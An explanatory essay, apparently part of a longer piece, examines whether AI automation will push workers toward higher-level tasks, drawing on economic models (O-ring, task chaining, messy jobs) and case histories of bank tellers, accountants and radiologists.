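# Does automation still move people up to higher-level work when AI can do that work too?

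## The argument and what it assumes

The move-up argument is that when machines take over a level of work, people move to a higher level and remain needed there. Economists, executives and engineers have long used it to answer fears of mass unemployment. They now apply it to AI, arguing that when the system writes the code or drafts the report, the person still directs it, reviews the result and decides what to do next. Such fears are centuries old, and the feared collapse in employment never came. *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) recounts that Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she thought it would make beggars of her subjects. John Maynard Keynes named the worry "technological unemployment" in 1930, and in 1965 the computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would match people at any kind of work within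 twenty years.

The argument's best defenders concede that automation eliminates particular jobs and leaves some people worse off, but they claim that it increases the need for higher-level work overall. They argue that a machine's output is worth little until someone at the level above has asked for it, checked it and found a use for it. When automation makes lower-level work cheaper, there is more output to direct and check, so more people are needed at the level above. AI poses a problem for this argument because it may be able to do the directing and checking too.

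### One job, taken apart

A bookkeeper's job at a small building firm is a bundle of tasks, which are units of work that a person or a machine can perform. She types in invoices, matches them against the bank statement, works out which bills the firm can pay this week, checks the month's accounts for mistakes, and talks to the owner about whether to bid for a bigger contract. These tasks sit at different levels of work. The lowest level is carrying out tasks, such as typing in invoices, and the middle level is planning and reviewing them, such as scheduling payments and checking the accounts. The highest level is choosing aims, such as whether the firm should grow, which is mostly the owner's decision.

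Now the firm buys software that reads invoices. The software is a substitute for her typing, meaning that it replaces that labour. It may also be a complement to her checking, meaning that it makes her remaining work more valuable, since there are more records to check and she has more time to check them. Because one program can be both, the number of tasks a machine can do is a poor guide to how many jobs will be lost.

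Suppose the next version also schedules the payments and checks the accounts. She can then move up again only if the owner wants more help choosing goals than he does today.

### From compilers to cash machines

Software engineers make a version of this argument from the history of their own field. Early programmers wrote instructions in the numeric code of a particular machine. Then compilers, programs that translate a more readable language into that code, made this unnecessary. Programmers moved to higher-level work, and the occupation grew far larger. Haldar describes a later example in *Automating software engineering*. Web developers used to build the standard pages for creating and editing records by hand, until frameworks such as Ruby on Rails automated the repetitive parts. Haldar concludes that in software "there is always a higher level to climb to."

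Haldar was answering the technology writer Nicholas Carr, who thought people eventually run out of higher-level work to move up to. In Carr's view, automation at some point takes over analysis, diagnosis and judgment, and people move down to giving the machine inputs and monitoring it.

The best-known case outside software is the bank teller. The economist James Bessen found that the number of US teller jobs did not fall as banks installed cash machines from the 1970s and added them quickly from the mid-1990s. President Obama, in remarks reproduced in Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), had used the cash machine as an example of businesses learning to manage with fewer workers. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) gives two reasons why teller jobs did not fall. First, the machines cut the number of tellers that an average urban branch needed from 20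 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43 percent more of them in urban areas. Second, the remaining tasks became more valuable, because tellers handled less cash and spent more time building relationships with customers, to whom they could sell profitable services.

Bessen's figures are slightly less encouraging than the story people tell with them. Each branch had 65 percent as many tellers, and there were 1.43 times as many branches, which leaves 93 percent of the original staff. On these figures alone, the new branches did not quite make up for the lost jobs. Cash machines also did not produce the new branches alone. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, credit deregulation in the 1980s and 1990s with enabling the long expansion.

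Then the number of teller jobs began to fall. In 2006 there were 608,000, according to that year's edition of *Tellers*, a page in the US government's careers handbook. Forecasters expected growth because banks were opening branches in supermarkets and shopping malls, but they warned that electronic banking would reduce the need for tellers in the long run. A later edition of *Tellers* lists 560,000 jobs for 2010, and the current edition, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists 339,200 for 2025, 44 percent below 2006.

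| Year | Teller jobs | Official forecast for the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 608,000 | up 13% |
| 2010 | 560,000 | up 1% |
| 2025 | 339,200 | down 13% |

The cause was mostly mobile banking. Schickling (2026) writes in *Vanguard Chief Economist* that mobile banking automated the whole trip to the bank, whereas the cash machine had automated only one task. The share of customers who called branches their main way of banking fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the number of US branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000.

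Schickling presents this history as reassuring, on the grounds that AI is still in its cash-machine phase. It can equally serve as a warning that higher-level work can depend on lower-level work. Tellers' relationship work depended on customers coming in to deposit cheques. When customers stopped coming, much of that work disappeared, as the cash handling had, even though nobody had built a machine that was better than tellers at relationships.

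In a passage published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, Bessen wrote that the optimistic reading depends on automation staying partial. If machines automate a job completely, employment in it has to fall, but if they automate only part of it, even most of it, employment may rise.

### New tasks as the answer to the horse

The labour economist David Autor gave the argument its standard academic statement in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). He argues that automation substitutes for labour, as its buyers intend, but also complements labour and raises output in ways that increase demand for workers. He says commentators tend to see only the substitution. Computers take over routine tasks that can be written down as rules. According to the summary published by Autor's research group at MIT, this raises people's relative advantage in problem-solving, adaptability and creativity.

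Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo turned a related idea into a formal model in *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2016). They were replying to Wassily Leontief, who had compared workers with the horses that engines made redundant. They argue that people differ from horses because people have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks.

In the model, the economy produces its output from a range of tasks ordered by complexity, running from N − 1 to N. Machines can perform every task up to I, and only people can perform those above it. Automation raises I. Inventing new tasks raises N, and each new task replaces the simplest one in the range. If firms automate everything they can, people keep a share of the range equal to N − I. If N is 10 and I is 9.4, that share is 0.6. Automation that raises I to 9.6 cuts it to 0.4, and new tasks that raise N to 10.2 bring it back to 0.6.

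Acemoglu and Restrepo also explain why automation and the creation of new tasks might keep pace. Automation lowers the cost of producing with labour, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to invent tasks for people. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, every task is eventually automated. If automation becomes permanently easier relative to inventing new tasks, the economy settles at lower employment and a lower share of income for labour.

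Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence comes from job titles. US employment grew by 17.5 percent between 1980 and 2007, and they attribute about half of that to the faster growth of occupations with many new titles. The correlation is strong, but it may also arise because growing occupations attract new titles. Their later accounting, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), is less encouraging. They find that slower employment growth over three decades goes together with faster displacement of workers, a weaker contribution from new tasks and slower productivity growth.

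The advantage of people in new tasks is something the model starts from. It is not a result. Every new task arrives above the point I, where by construction only people can do it. A machine that could pick up a new task as soon as anyone invented it would move I up together with N, and the human stretch would not recover. (Comparative advantage is relative, so people might keep some tasks even if machines did all of them better, but at what wage is a separate matter.)

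### Two meanings of judgment

Defenders of the move-up argument often say that people will end up exercising judgment, a word that covers two activities. One is deciding what is wanted, such as whether the building firm should keep three months' cash in reserve or buy a second van. The other is assessing whether something is right or likely, such as whether an invoice is a duplicate or whether a customer will pay.

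The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb made a similar distinction in their book *Prediction Machines* (2018). They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, and define prediction as using the information one has to produce information one lacks. By judgment they mean working out what each outcome is worth. A bank's system can estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, but someone has to decide how much worse it is to approve a fraudulent payment than to decline a legitimate one. Prediction and judgment are complements, so cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable.

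By their definitions, much of what people call judgment at work is prediction, including spotting a duplicate invoice and much of reviewing, diagnosing and forecasting. Their reasoning therefore supports a continuing role for people in deciding what is wanted, but not in checking work. People who argue that workers will move up often rely on the need for someone to decide what is wanted, but the number of jobs they expect depends on checking, since a firm needs only a limited number of people to set its goals.

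The two meanings appear together in recent work. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) expect people to shift toward specification (deciding what is wanted), verification (assessing what is right) and oversight. They report that the shift appears in experiments but is so far "barely visible" in field data on the labour market.

Jason Furman once ran the Council of Economic Advisers, the US president's in-house economists. Furman (2026) estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of thirty-five did. He treats working out what the council should do in future as a different and more important question.

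### Five assumptions

As its defenders usually tell it, the move-up argument needs all of the following:

1. A higher level of work exists above the one the machines have taken.
2. Work at that level becomes more valuable.
3. People are better at it than machines.
4. There are enough places at that level, and people can reach them.
5. Machines reach that level more slowly than people do.

History supports the first two assumptions, with exceptions. Power looms automated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, but Bessen reports that the number of factory weavers grew. Weavers moved up to coordinating several looms, and late in the century their wages rose sharply compared with those of other workers. That outcome depended on how much demand for cloth grew as it became cheaper, and on whether the weavers' remaining tasks were bottlenecks, meaning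 tasks that limit total output however well the others are done. Moving to higher-level work does not always increase demand for workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects improved cash machines to let tellers concentrate on the most complex customer service, and for that reason expects banks to need fewer tellers.

The argument assumes there are enough higher-level jobs to move into, and this assumption is weaker than the reassuring versions admit. If Furman is right about the council, ten people move up and the other twenty-five need other work. New occupations do appear, but often not for the people who were displaced. Autor said in an interview discussed by Wladawsky-Berger (2026) that an economy can destroy a million jobs and create a million, with the new work going largely to other people. Schickling's list of the jobs that mobile banking created includes cybersecurity analysts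 and payment-platform engineers, while tellers usually need only a high school diploma. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller job postings have fallen by almost two-thirds since 2010. Even in an occupation that survives, the gains can go to only a few people. Bessen found that the best-paid tenth of graphic designers benefited from the move to the web, while the median designer's wage stagnated for thirty years.

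The older cases are much weaker evidence on whether people are better than machines at higher-level work, or whether they reach it first. Each of those machines did one kind of work. A cash machine never got better at selling mortgages, a loom could not coordinate other looms, and a compiler could not choose which program to write. People who moved up did not have to compete with machines at the higher level, and they had time to make the move. They needed that time. By Bessen's account, factory wages in the Industrial Revolution were flat for decades, until training and technical skills became standardized.

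Both Bessen and Autor assumed that machines would remain less capable than people at some kinds of work. In 2015 Bessen thought that computers lacked the bedside manner to guide patients through hard choices, and noted that computer scientists did not expect this to change soon. Autor drew the limit of automation at tasks that people could write down as rules, but systems that learn from examples do not need the rules. The speed of progress has also changed. Margondai and colleagues cite measurements in which the length of task that AI systems complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they point out that succeeding half the time is nowhere near good enough for unsupervised work. They also find that on well-defined tasks, systems have repeatedly gone from well below expert performance to expert level or beyond in one to two years. Most people need longer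 than that to train for a new profession.

### Where economists stood in 2026

In a *Wall Street Journal* exchange on AI and jobs with Anton Korinek and Martha Gimbel, published on June 28, 2026, Autor said, "Technology automates, it complements and it creates new expertise and new work" (quoted in MIT News, *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*). He did not foresee a world in which human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value. This is a weak claim, since a skill can keep some value even if fewer people are employed to use it, at lower pay. Autor's considered view is also more open than the remark suggests. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, present scenarios that range from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labour.

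Korinek takes the far end of that range more seriously. A Carnegie Endowment paper on the debate lists him among "the alarmed" and Autor, with an asterisk, among "the excited". In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026), AI displaces workers who must then look for jobs in other occupations, and the results depend on how fast AI improves. In the modest scenario, AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to the unemployment rate by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, close to a fifth of cognitive workers have no job, and labour's share of national income falls from 60 percent to 45 percent.

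Gimbel, an economist at the Budget Lab at Yale, has emphasized the transition. In an interview for the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, Gimbel said the pressing question about the coming technological shock is "how painful is it going to be?" Even if enough higher-level work eventually appears, people who lose their jobs in the meantime have to get by until it does.

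## Why automating part of a job can raise the value of the rest

The move-up argument assumes that the work left to people becomes more valuable when machines take the rest. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a hopeful version in which AI does 90 percent of a job and everyone spends the day on the other 10 percent, getting far more done. The economist Joshua Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers who lose 90 percent of their tasks might have less work to do, so clients would need fewer of them. The outcome depends first on how the tasks in a job fit together.

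### The O-ring model

In 1986 one faulty seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring in 1993. In many kinds of work a single bad step spoils the whole product, so his model multiplies the quality of the steps instead of adding them. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to the tasks within one person's job.

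Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through their model step by step. A job has n tasks, and its output Y is the product of their qualities:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The worker has h hours to divide among the tasks. The quality of a task done by hand is the worker's productivity, a, times the hours spent on it. The firm can instead rent a machine for any task at a cost r, and the machine does that task at a fixed quality θ. Since the tasks are all alike in the model, the worker does best by splitting the time evenly. Without machines, output is:

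Y = (ah/n)ⁿ

If machines take over k tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the n − k that remain:

Y = θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Comparing the two expressions, automation raises output when:

θᵏ > (ah)ᵏ × (n − k)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / nⁿ

A machine that matches the worker's old quality, ah/n, always passes this test when some tasks stay with the worker. A somewhat worse machine can pass it too, because the worker has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

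A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. A job has three tasks, and the quality of each task the worker does is three times the share of the day spent on it. A worker who does all three spends a third of the day on each, so each has a quality of 1.

| Tasks automated | Output if machine quality is 1 | Output if machine quality is 2 | Output if machine quality is 4 |
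|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Two | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| All three | 1 | 8 | 64 |

With machines of quality 1, a person who spends the whole day on the last task raises output from 1 to 3, so they are worth keeping unless the wage is very high. With machines of quality 4, the person's quality on the last task is still only 3. Keeping them cuts output from 64 to 48, so the firm would do better without them even if they worked for nothing.

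At machine quality 2, the person on the last task adds 4 units, twice as much as at quality 1. In this example, the person adds θ² × (3 − θ) when the machine's quality is θ. This amount peaks at θ = 2, when the machine is two-thirds as good as the worker's best, and falls to zero at θ = 3, when the machine catches up. A rising wage is therefore poor evidence that a job is safe. Gans also concedes that the effect on wages is harder to predict if full automation becomes credible, since the worker may be contributing more while the firm's alternative to the worker is also improving.

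Gans and Goldfarb draw three results from the model. First, looking at tasks one by one is misleading, because automating one changes the gain from automating another. At machine quality 2, the first machine adds 3.5 units of output and the second adds 7.5. Second, firms may automate in jumps, and may need to adopt several machines together, even if the technology improves smoothly. If each machine costs the equivalent of 4 units of output, the first does not pay for itself, but two together cost 8 and add 11. Third, workers' income can rise under partial automation, because good machines multiply the value of the bottleneck tasks that people still do.

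These results count against the popular practice of forecasting job losses from exposure indices, which measure the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In the best-known estimate, Eloundou and colleagues (2023) found that about 80 percent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19 percent at least half. Gans and Goldfarb argue that adding up tasks this way overstates displacement when the tasks are complements. Some evidence from firms supports this argument. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hampole and colleagues in which higher average exposure reduces a firm's demand for labour, but exposure concentrated in particular tasks can increase it, as workers shift to the remaining tasks.

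The model gives only limited support to the move-up argument, though, because it doesn't distinguish between levels of work. The last task left to the person could be typing in invoices as easily as advising the owner. The model also assumes that quality keeps rising in proportion to the time spent. With an extra hour to check the accounts, the bookkeeper at the building firm might find more mistakes, but an extra day would probably turn up few beyond those. After that, her spare time is useful only if there are more accounts to check.

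### How much more customers buy

When the labour needed for each unit halves, employment rises only if customers buy more than twice as many units. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten a day and customers still want only ten a day, the firm needs one worker. If lower prices raise demand to hundreds a day, the firm hires more workers.

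Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Imas puts the dividing line at 1, which is right if the price falls as fast as the labour per unit, but often the price falls more slowly. Suppose wages are half of a product's cost and the firm passes all its savings on to customers. Halving the labour per unit then lowers the price by only a quarter, but sales still have to double to keep everyone employed, which requires an elasticity of about 2.4.

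Better quality can also bring in customers, including people who went without the service before. But people want only so much of some things. In *A big catch-up*, Coyle (2026) gives the example of tax forms, which few people would fill in more often because help had become cheaper. The focus mechanism could make tax preparers much better at their job, and the country could still need fewer of them.

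### Losing the expert part or the inexpert part

Autor and Thompson ask which tasks automation removes from a job. They define expert tasks as problem-solving and decision-making that require specialized knowledge and training. Their main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations, but with opposite results.

For accounting clerks, software took over routine bookkeeping and left the exceptions, problem-solving and dealings with clients. The average remaining task required more expertise, so fewer people could do the job, and those who could were worth more. In such cases, wages can rise while employment falls. Inventory clerks lost more of their expert tasks, and the occupation became, in Autor and Thompson's words, "more accessible but less lucrative." When that happens, more people qualify, so employment can grow and wages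 fall.

The accounting clerks better support the argument that automation moves people up, because those who stayed did move to harder work, though there were fewer jobs for them. The inventory clerks kept their jobs by moving to easier work. In many jobs, older rule-based software took over the less expert tasks, but AI that can diagnose a problem or draft a plan may take the expert tasks first. If it schedules the builder's payments and checks the accounts, the bookkeeper may be left chasing missing receipts.

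Firms can also redivide tasks among jobs after automating some of them. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that this can save a senior job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. In the paper's model, a job's wage changes with its most expert task. A study of the senior job alone would therefore show a worker who stayed, perhaps with a raise, but miss the loss of the less expert job.

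### Automating a whole run of steps

The O-ring model leaves out the order in which people do their tasks. In practice, one step feeds the next, and someone has to check the work along the way. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models both. In its example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do any of the three middle steps separately, with the data scientist checking each result. It could also do all three in a row, using the output of each step in the next, with the data scientist checking only the report.

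One check therefore covers the whole chain, and adding a step doesn't require another check, though it does make failure more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each check takes 30 minutes and the AI starts again whenever the result is wrong. If the AI gets both the analysis and the report right 81 percent of the time, the data scientist spends an average of 37 minutes on checks. If the AI also finds the data, with a 95 percent success rate at that step, the average rises to 39 minutes. Finding the data by hand might take 20 minutes, and checking the AI's data separately might take 30, so a person would be the better choice for that step on its own. But when the step is part of the chain, giving it to the AI adds only 2 minutes of checking.

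This is how a step can go to AI even when a person has the comparative advantage in it. The result matters beyond routine office work because Acemoglu and Restrepo's model relies on comparative advantage to keep new tasks with people. It also weakens the idea that cheaper output always means more checking. If one check of three steps replaces three separate checks, and each check takes as long as before, output has to triple before the amount of checking returns to its original level.

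Demirer and colleagues tested the model using official US descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, ratings of how exposed those tasks are to AI, and Anthropic's data on what AI actually does. They found that the steps AI carries out tend to be next to each other in the workflow. Occupations whose exposed steps are scattered use AI less than others with the same share of exposed steps. AI is also more likely to do a given kind of step in occupations where it does the neighbouring ones. These findings fit the theory, but they depend on a GPT model's ordering of the steps in each occupation, and neighbouring steps may simply resemble each other in ways the ratings miss.

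In *Workflows and Automation*, Philip Trammell gets a related result by assuming that doing one task often makes a person better at related tasks. Automating the first few tasks in such a group may add little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more. This learning effect works against the focus mechanism, in which giving up a task only frees time. It also means that a long period in which AI seems to change little is a weaker guide to what comes next than one might hope. Demirer and colleagues likewise expect small improvements in AI to have almost no effect until they pass some threshold, when a different way of organizing the work suddenly becomes cheaper.

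### While one task resists

Marginal Revolution's post *O-Ring Automation* quotes Gans and Goldfarb's abstract and concludes that labour's share of income is "unlikely to collapse." That conclusion depends on at least one important task in most jobs remaining hard to automate. The model shows what such a task is worth while people still do it, but gives no reason why it should remain hard to automate.

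Multiplication can also hurt the worker. In the three-task example, suppose a person is one point worse at the last task than the best available machine. If the other two machines have quality 1, using the person lowers the firm's output by 1 unit. If they have quality 4, it lowers output by 16. As the rest of the process improves, the firm therefore has more reason to replace a person who is slightly worse than the machine.

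Firms also have the most to gain from automating the last task. Imas imagines a technology that costs $10 million to install. If it automates one task out of twenty, the firm still has to pay someone to do the other nineteen, but if it automates the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage. This is why Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure indices. Roughly 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living, and on long-haul routes driving is most of the job. One reader commented under the essay that, on this model, white-collar workers will become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

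The best economic reason to expect people to keep some work is the cost of the last few points of accuracy. Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 experts about the accuracy required for 420 vision-related tasks in 263 occupations. Each further gain in accuracy takes disproportionately more data and computing, so a firm often does best to have AI handle part of a task and pay people to do the rest. They estimate that an individual firm could profitably automate work that accounts for only about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks, and they argue that partial automation is often permanently the cheapest arrangement.

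That 11 percent assumes each firm pays for its own system. When one supplier can sell the same system to every firm with the same task, the firms share the fixed costs, and Li and colleagues find that the share worth automating rises sharply. Firms that adopt such a system typically automate the large majority of the task. People keep a small but real part of it, and how many people that part employs depends, as before, on demand. Economists also disagree about the economy as a whole. Ben Jones argues in KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)* that some bottlenecks will always remain for people, while the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) predicts that even complementary tasks will be completely automated in the long run.

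### Messy jobs

The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu offer a different reason to expect people to keep their place. Their 2026 book *Messy Jobs* argues that a job is protected by how hard its tasks are to separate, and very little by how difficult it is. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) reports their test, which is whether the rest of the job still works after one task is removed. A clean job has a single task, repeated often, with a result that is easy to verify, and truck driving comes close. Garicano's favourite example of a messy job is the bank manager who looks after small businesses. AI can research a client's finances, but the manager needs to know that research thoroughly to handle the meeting that follows.

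Garicano, in *The task is not the job*, names three things that hold a bundle of tasks together:

- Nobody can tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A routine call about a bug may turn into a delicate one about the account, and switching between AI and a person in the middle is expensive.
- Doing one task makes the worker better at another.
- When several contributors produce one result, it is hard to say who caused a failure, and clients and regulators want a person who will answer for it.

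Garicano adds that managers settle conflicts between people with different interests, and that others accept their decisions partly because managers can be sued or fired.

Garicano's figures for accounting fit this explanation well. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automating accountants and auditors at 94 percent. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, and official forecasters expect that number to grow by 5 percent through 2034. They expect the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6 percent over the decade. Accountants interpret the law for a particular client and sign the audit, while clerks mostly record and reconcile.

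Travel agents are a less clear example. Online booking took over the part of their work that was easy to separate, and the agents who stayed moved on to planning expensive trips. Their average weekly earnings rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. But employment is more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak. The agents who stayed may also have been the better-paid ones all along, in which case the average would have risen even if nobody had moved up to higher-level work.

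These bundles may not last. In the talk summarized in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano describes unbundling as the main threat to workers. If it becomes cheaper to coordinate people and AI, firms will split jobs up, and people will crowd into the simplified roles that remain, pushing down pay. In related work by the three economists, splitting jobs up also raises productivity the most, so firms have good reason to try it. Garicano acknowledges that there is little good research on which bundles will survive.

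A more serious difficulty is that there is no need to split a job if AI can do all of it. A manager at a customer service firm in Hangzhou told Wu that separating routine questions from delicate ones would mean too many switches between AI and human agents. That is now a reason to keep people on the calls, but it would become a reason to give AI the entire call if AI got good enough at the delicate questions. Demirer and colleagues expect something similar in tutoring, where explaining, diagnosing and responding alternate so quickly that handing single steps to AI saves little. They suggest that AI might instead take over the whole of tutoring once it can do every step well enough. Someone would still have to answer for the result, which favours a person, but Garicano thinks AI could in principle take on that responsibility too, if courts and licensing bodies built the institutions for it.

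## Radiology: AI reads images and demand for radiologists grows

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that within five years, or ten at most, AI would be better than these doctors at interpreting X-rays and other medical images. Ten years have passed, and the United States and Britain both have more radiologists than they did in 2016.

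Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosing images from his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on much outside Hinton's field. Unlike the prediction, the advice also risked causing a shortage. Specialist training in Britain takes 5.8 years on average, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, so a country that stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have run short of new ones from about 2022, whether or not AI could do their work by then.

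Hinton has since revised the claim twice. In an email quoted by Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, he wrote that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He gave further reasons in a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said demand for health care is elastic, so faster reading leads to more scans. He also said he had based his idea of the job on a former student who did not much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. He said he did not know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

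### Numbers, pay and vacancies

The number of US radiologists enrolled with Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, grew by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023 (Imaging Technology News, 2024). An economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the growth over the past ten years closer to 10 percent. Lohr found that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, which has invested heavily in AI, had grown by 55 percent since 2016, to more than 400.

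| Measure | Place and date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists enrolled in Medicare | US, 2023 | 36,024, up from 30,723 in 2014 | Imaging Technology News |
| Average pay | US, 2025 | $571,000, up 9% in a year | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Open job postings | US, May 2026 | 7,469, of which 1,470 had been open for over 60 days | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Consultant radiologists (full-time equivalent) | UK, end of 2025 | 4,396, up 4.3% in a year | Royal College of Radiologists |
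| Shortfall of consultants | UK, 2025 | 2,313, or 32% | Royal College of Radiologists |
| Complex scans, such as CT and MRI | England, 2024/25 | up 9% in a year | Royal College of Radiologists |

*AI isn't replacing radiologists*, an essay by the researcher Deena Mousa in Works in Progress, gives a lower figure for US radiologists' pay in 2025. It was $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015 before adjusting for inflation. The two pay figures probably describe successive years, since a 9 percent rise to $571,000 implies about $524,000 the year before.

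Vacancies are a less direct measure of demand than pay. Some exist because radiologists are leaving. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that the share who leave the US workforce each year rose from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022. The British shortfall is based on how many radiologists patients need, as estimated by a professional body that wants more training posts. Hospitals cannot always pay for that many, and 38 percent of UK departments had a hiring freeze in 2025. But the work still had to be done, and the health service spent £362 million that year on outside firms, overtime and temporary staff to get scans read, which would have paid for more than 3,000 consultants.

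### Narrow tools

Most radiology AI does one task on one kind of image, such as checking a chest CT scan for a lung nodule. Works in Progress reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models but only a minority of US imaging. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points when a model is used on images from a hospital it was not trained on. One radiologist described a tool that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding, because both look bright.

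This explains much of the past decade, but it depends entirely on what AI can do, which is changing. In June 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, gave "breakthrough" status to two systems that process a whole chest X-ray and draft the report (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). The status speeds up the FDA's review but is not permission to sell. Harrison.ai announced the same status for its drafting software in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). A system that drafts the whole report removes the need to pick the right model for each question.

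### The rest of the job

Hinton's former student was unusual. A 2012 study of three hospitals, cited by Works in Progress, found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that the other 64 percent included meals, as well as teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists never do. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, British consultants spend 48 percent of their time reporting on scans, alone or with a trainee. They spend another 16 percent in meetings where different specialists discuss patients, and 10 percent advising the doctors who order scans.

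On these figures, AI that read every image would take over between a third and a half of the job. The rest may not need a radiologist either. A radiologist can advise a surgeon about a tumour because she has studied the scan. If AI read the scan instead and could answer the surgeon's questions, the surgeon might not need to call her. Bank tellers lost their relationship work in a similar way when customers stopped coming in to deposit cheques.

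*Prediction Machines*, which Gans co-wrote, allowed for this by listing five roles that people would keep in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and overruling the machine. It said radiologists had a future only if they were better suited to those roles than other specialists. This explanation therefore also depends on what AI can do, but AI's ability to hold a conversation and its knowledge of the patient matter as much as its ability to read images. Hands-on procedures, such as guiding a catheter through an artery, are the exception because automating them would require robots.

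### Cheaper reading and more scans

Radiologists have become much more productive before. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' output rose within a year by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans. Works in Progress reports that no radiologists lost their jobs in the switch. Across the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. As hospitals digitized, the typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient sent home from the emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors also began to order scans, such as whole-body CT after an accident, that they had once reserved for exceptional cases.

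The growth has other causes besides cheaper reading. Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology* describes research that found less imaging in states that had reduced doctors' risk of being sued, which suggests that doctors order some scans to protect themselves. In England, the number of CT scans ordered by emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while attendances per head stayed level. The Royal College of Radiologists suspects that some of these scans replace a physical examination or a senior colleague's opinion.

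AI has probably contributed little to the growth in demand so far, because it has not much reduced the work of reading images. In the same census, 58 percent of UK departments used AI to help interpret images. Of those, 73 percent reported no change in workload, 13 percent a decrease and 15 percent an increase. One radiologist complained of having to check the software's readings of stroke scans, which were often wrong, and explain the errors in the report.

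Drafting tools may do better. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* describes a trial on nearly 12,000 chest X-rays in which AI drafts cut the average reading time from 189 seconds to 160. At that speed, a radiologist can read 18 percent more X-rays in a day. If AI sped up the reading of complex scans as much, and the number of those scans in Britain kept growing at its recent rate of 5.9 percent a year, the extra scans would take up all the time saved after about three years.

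Growth on that scale protects radiologists' jobs only while each scan still requires some of a radiologist's time. If AI could read scans alone, cheaper reading would still increase the number of scans, but the AI would do the additional work.

### Rules that require a physician

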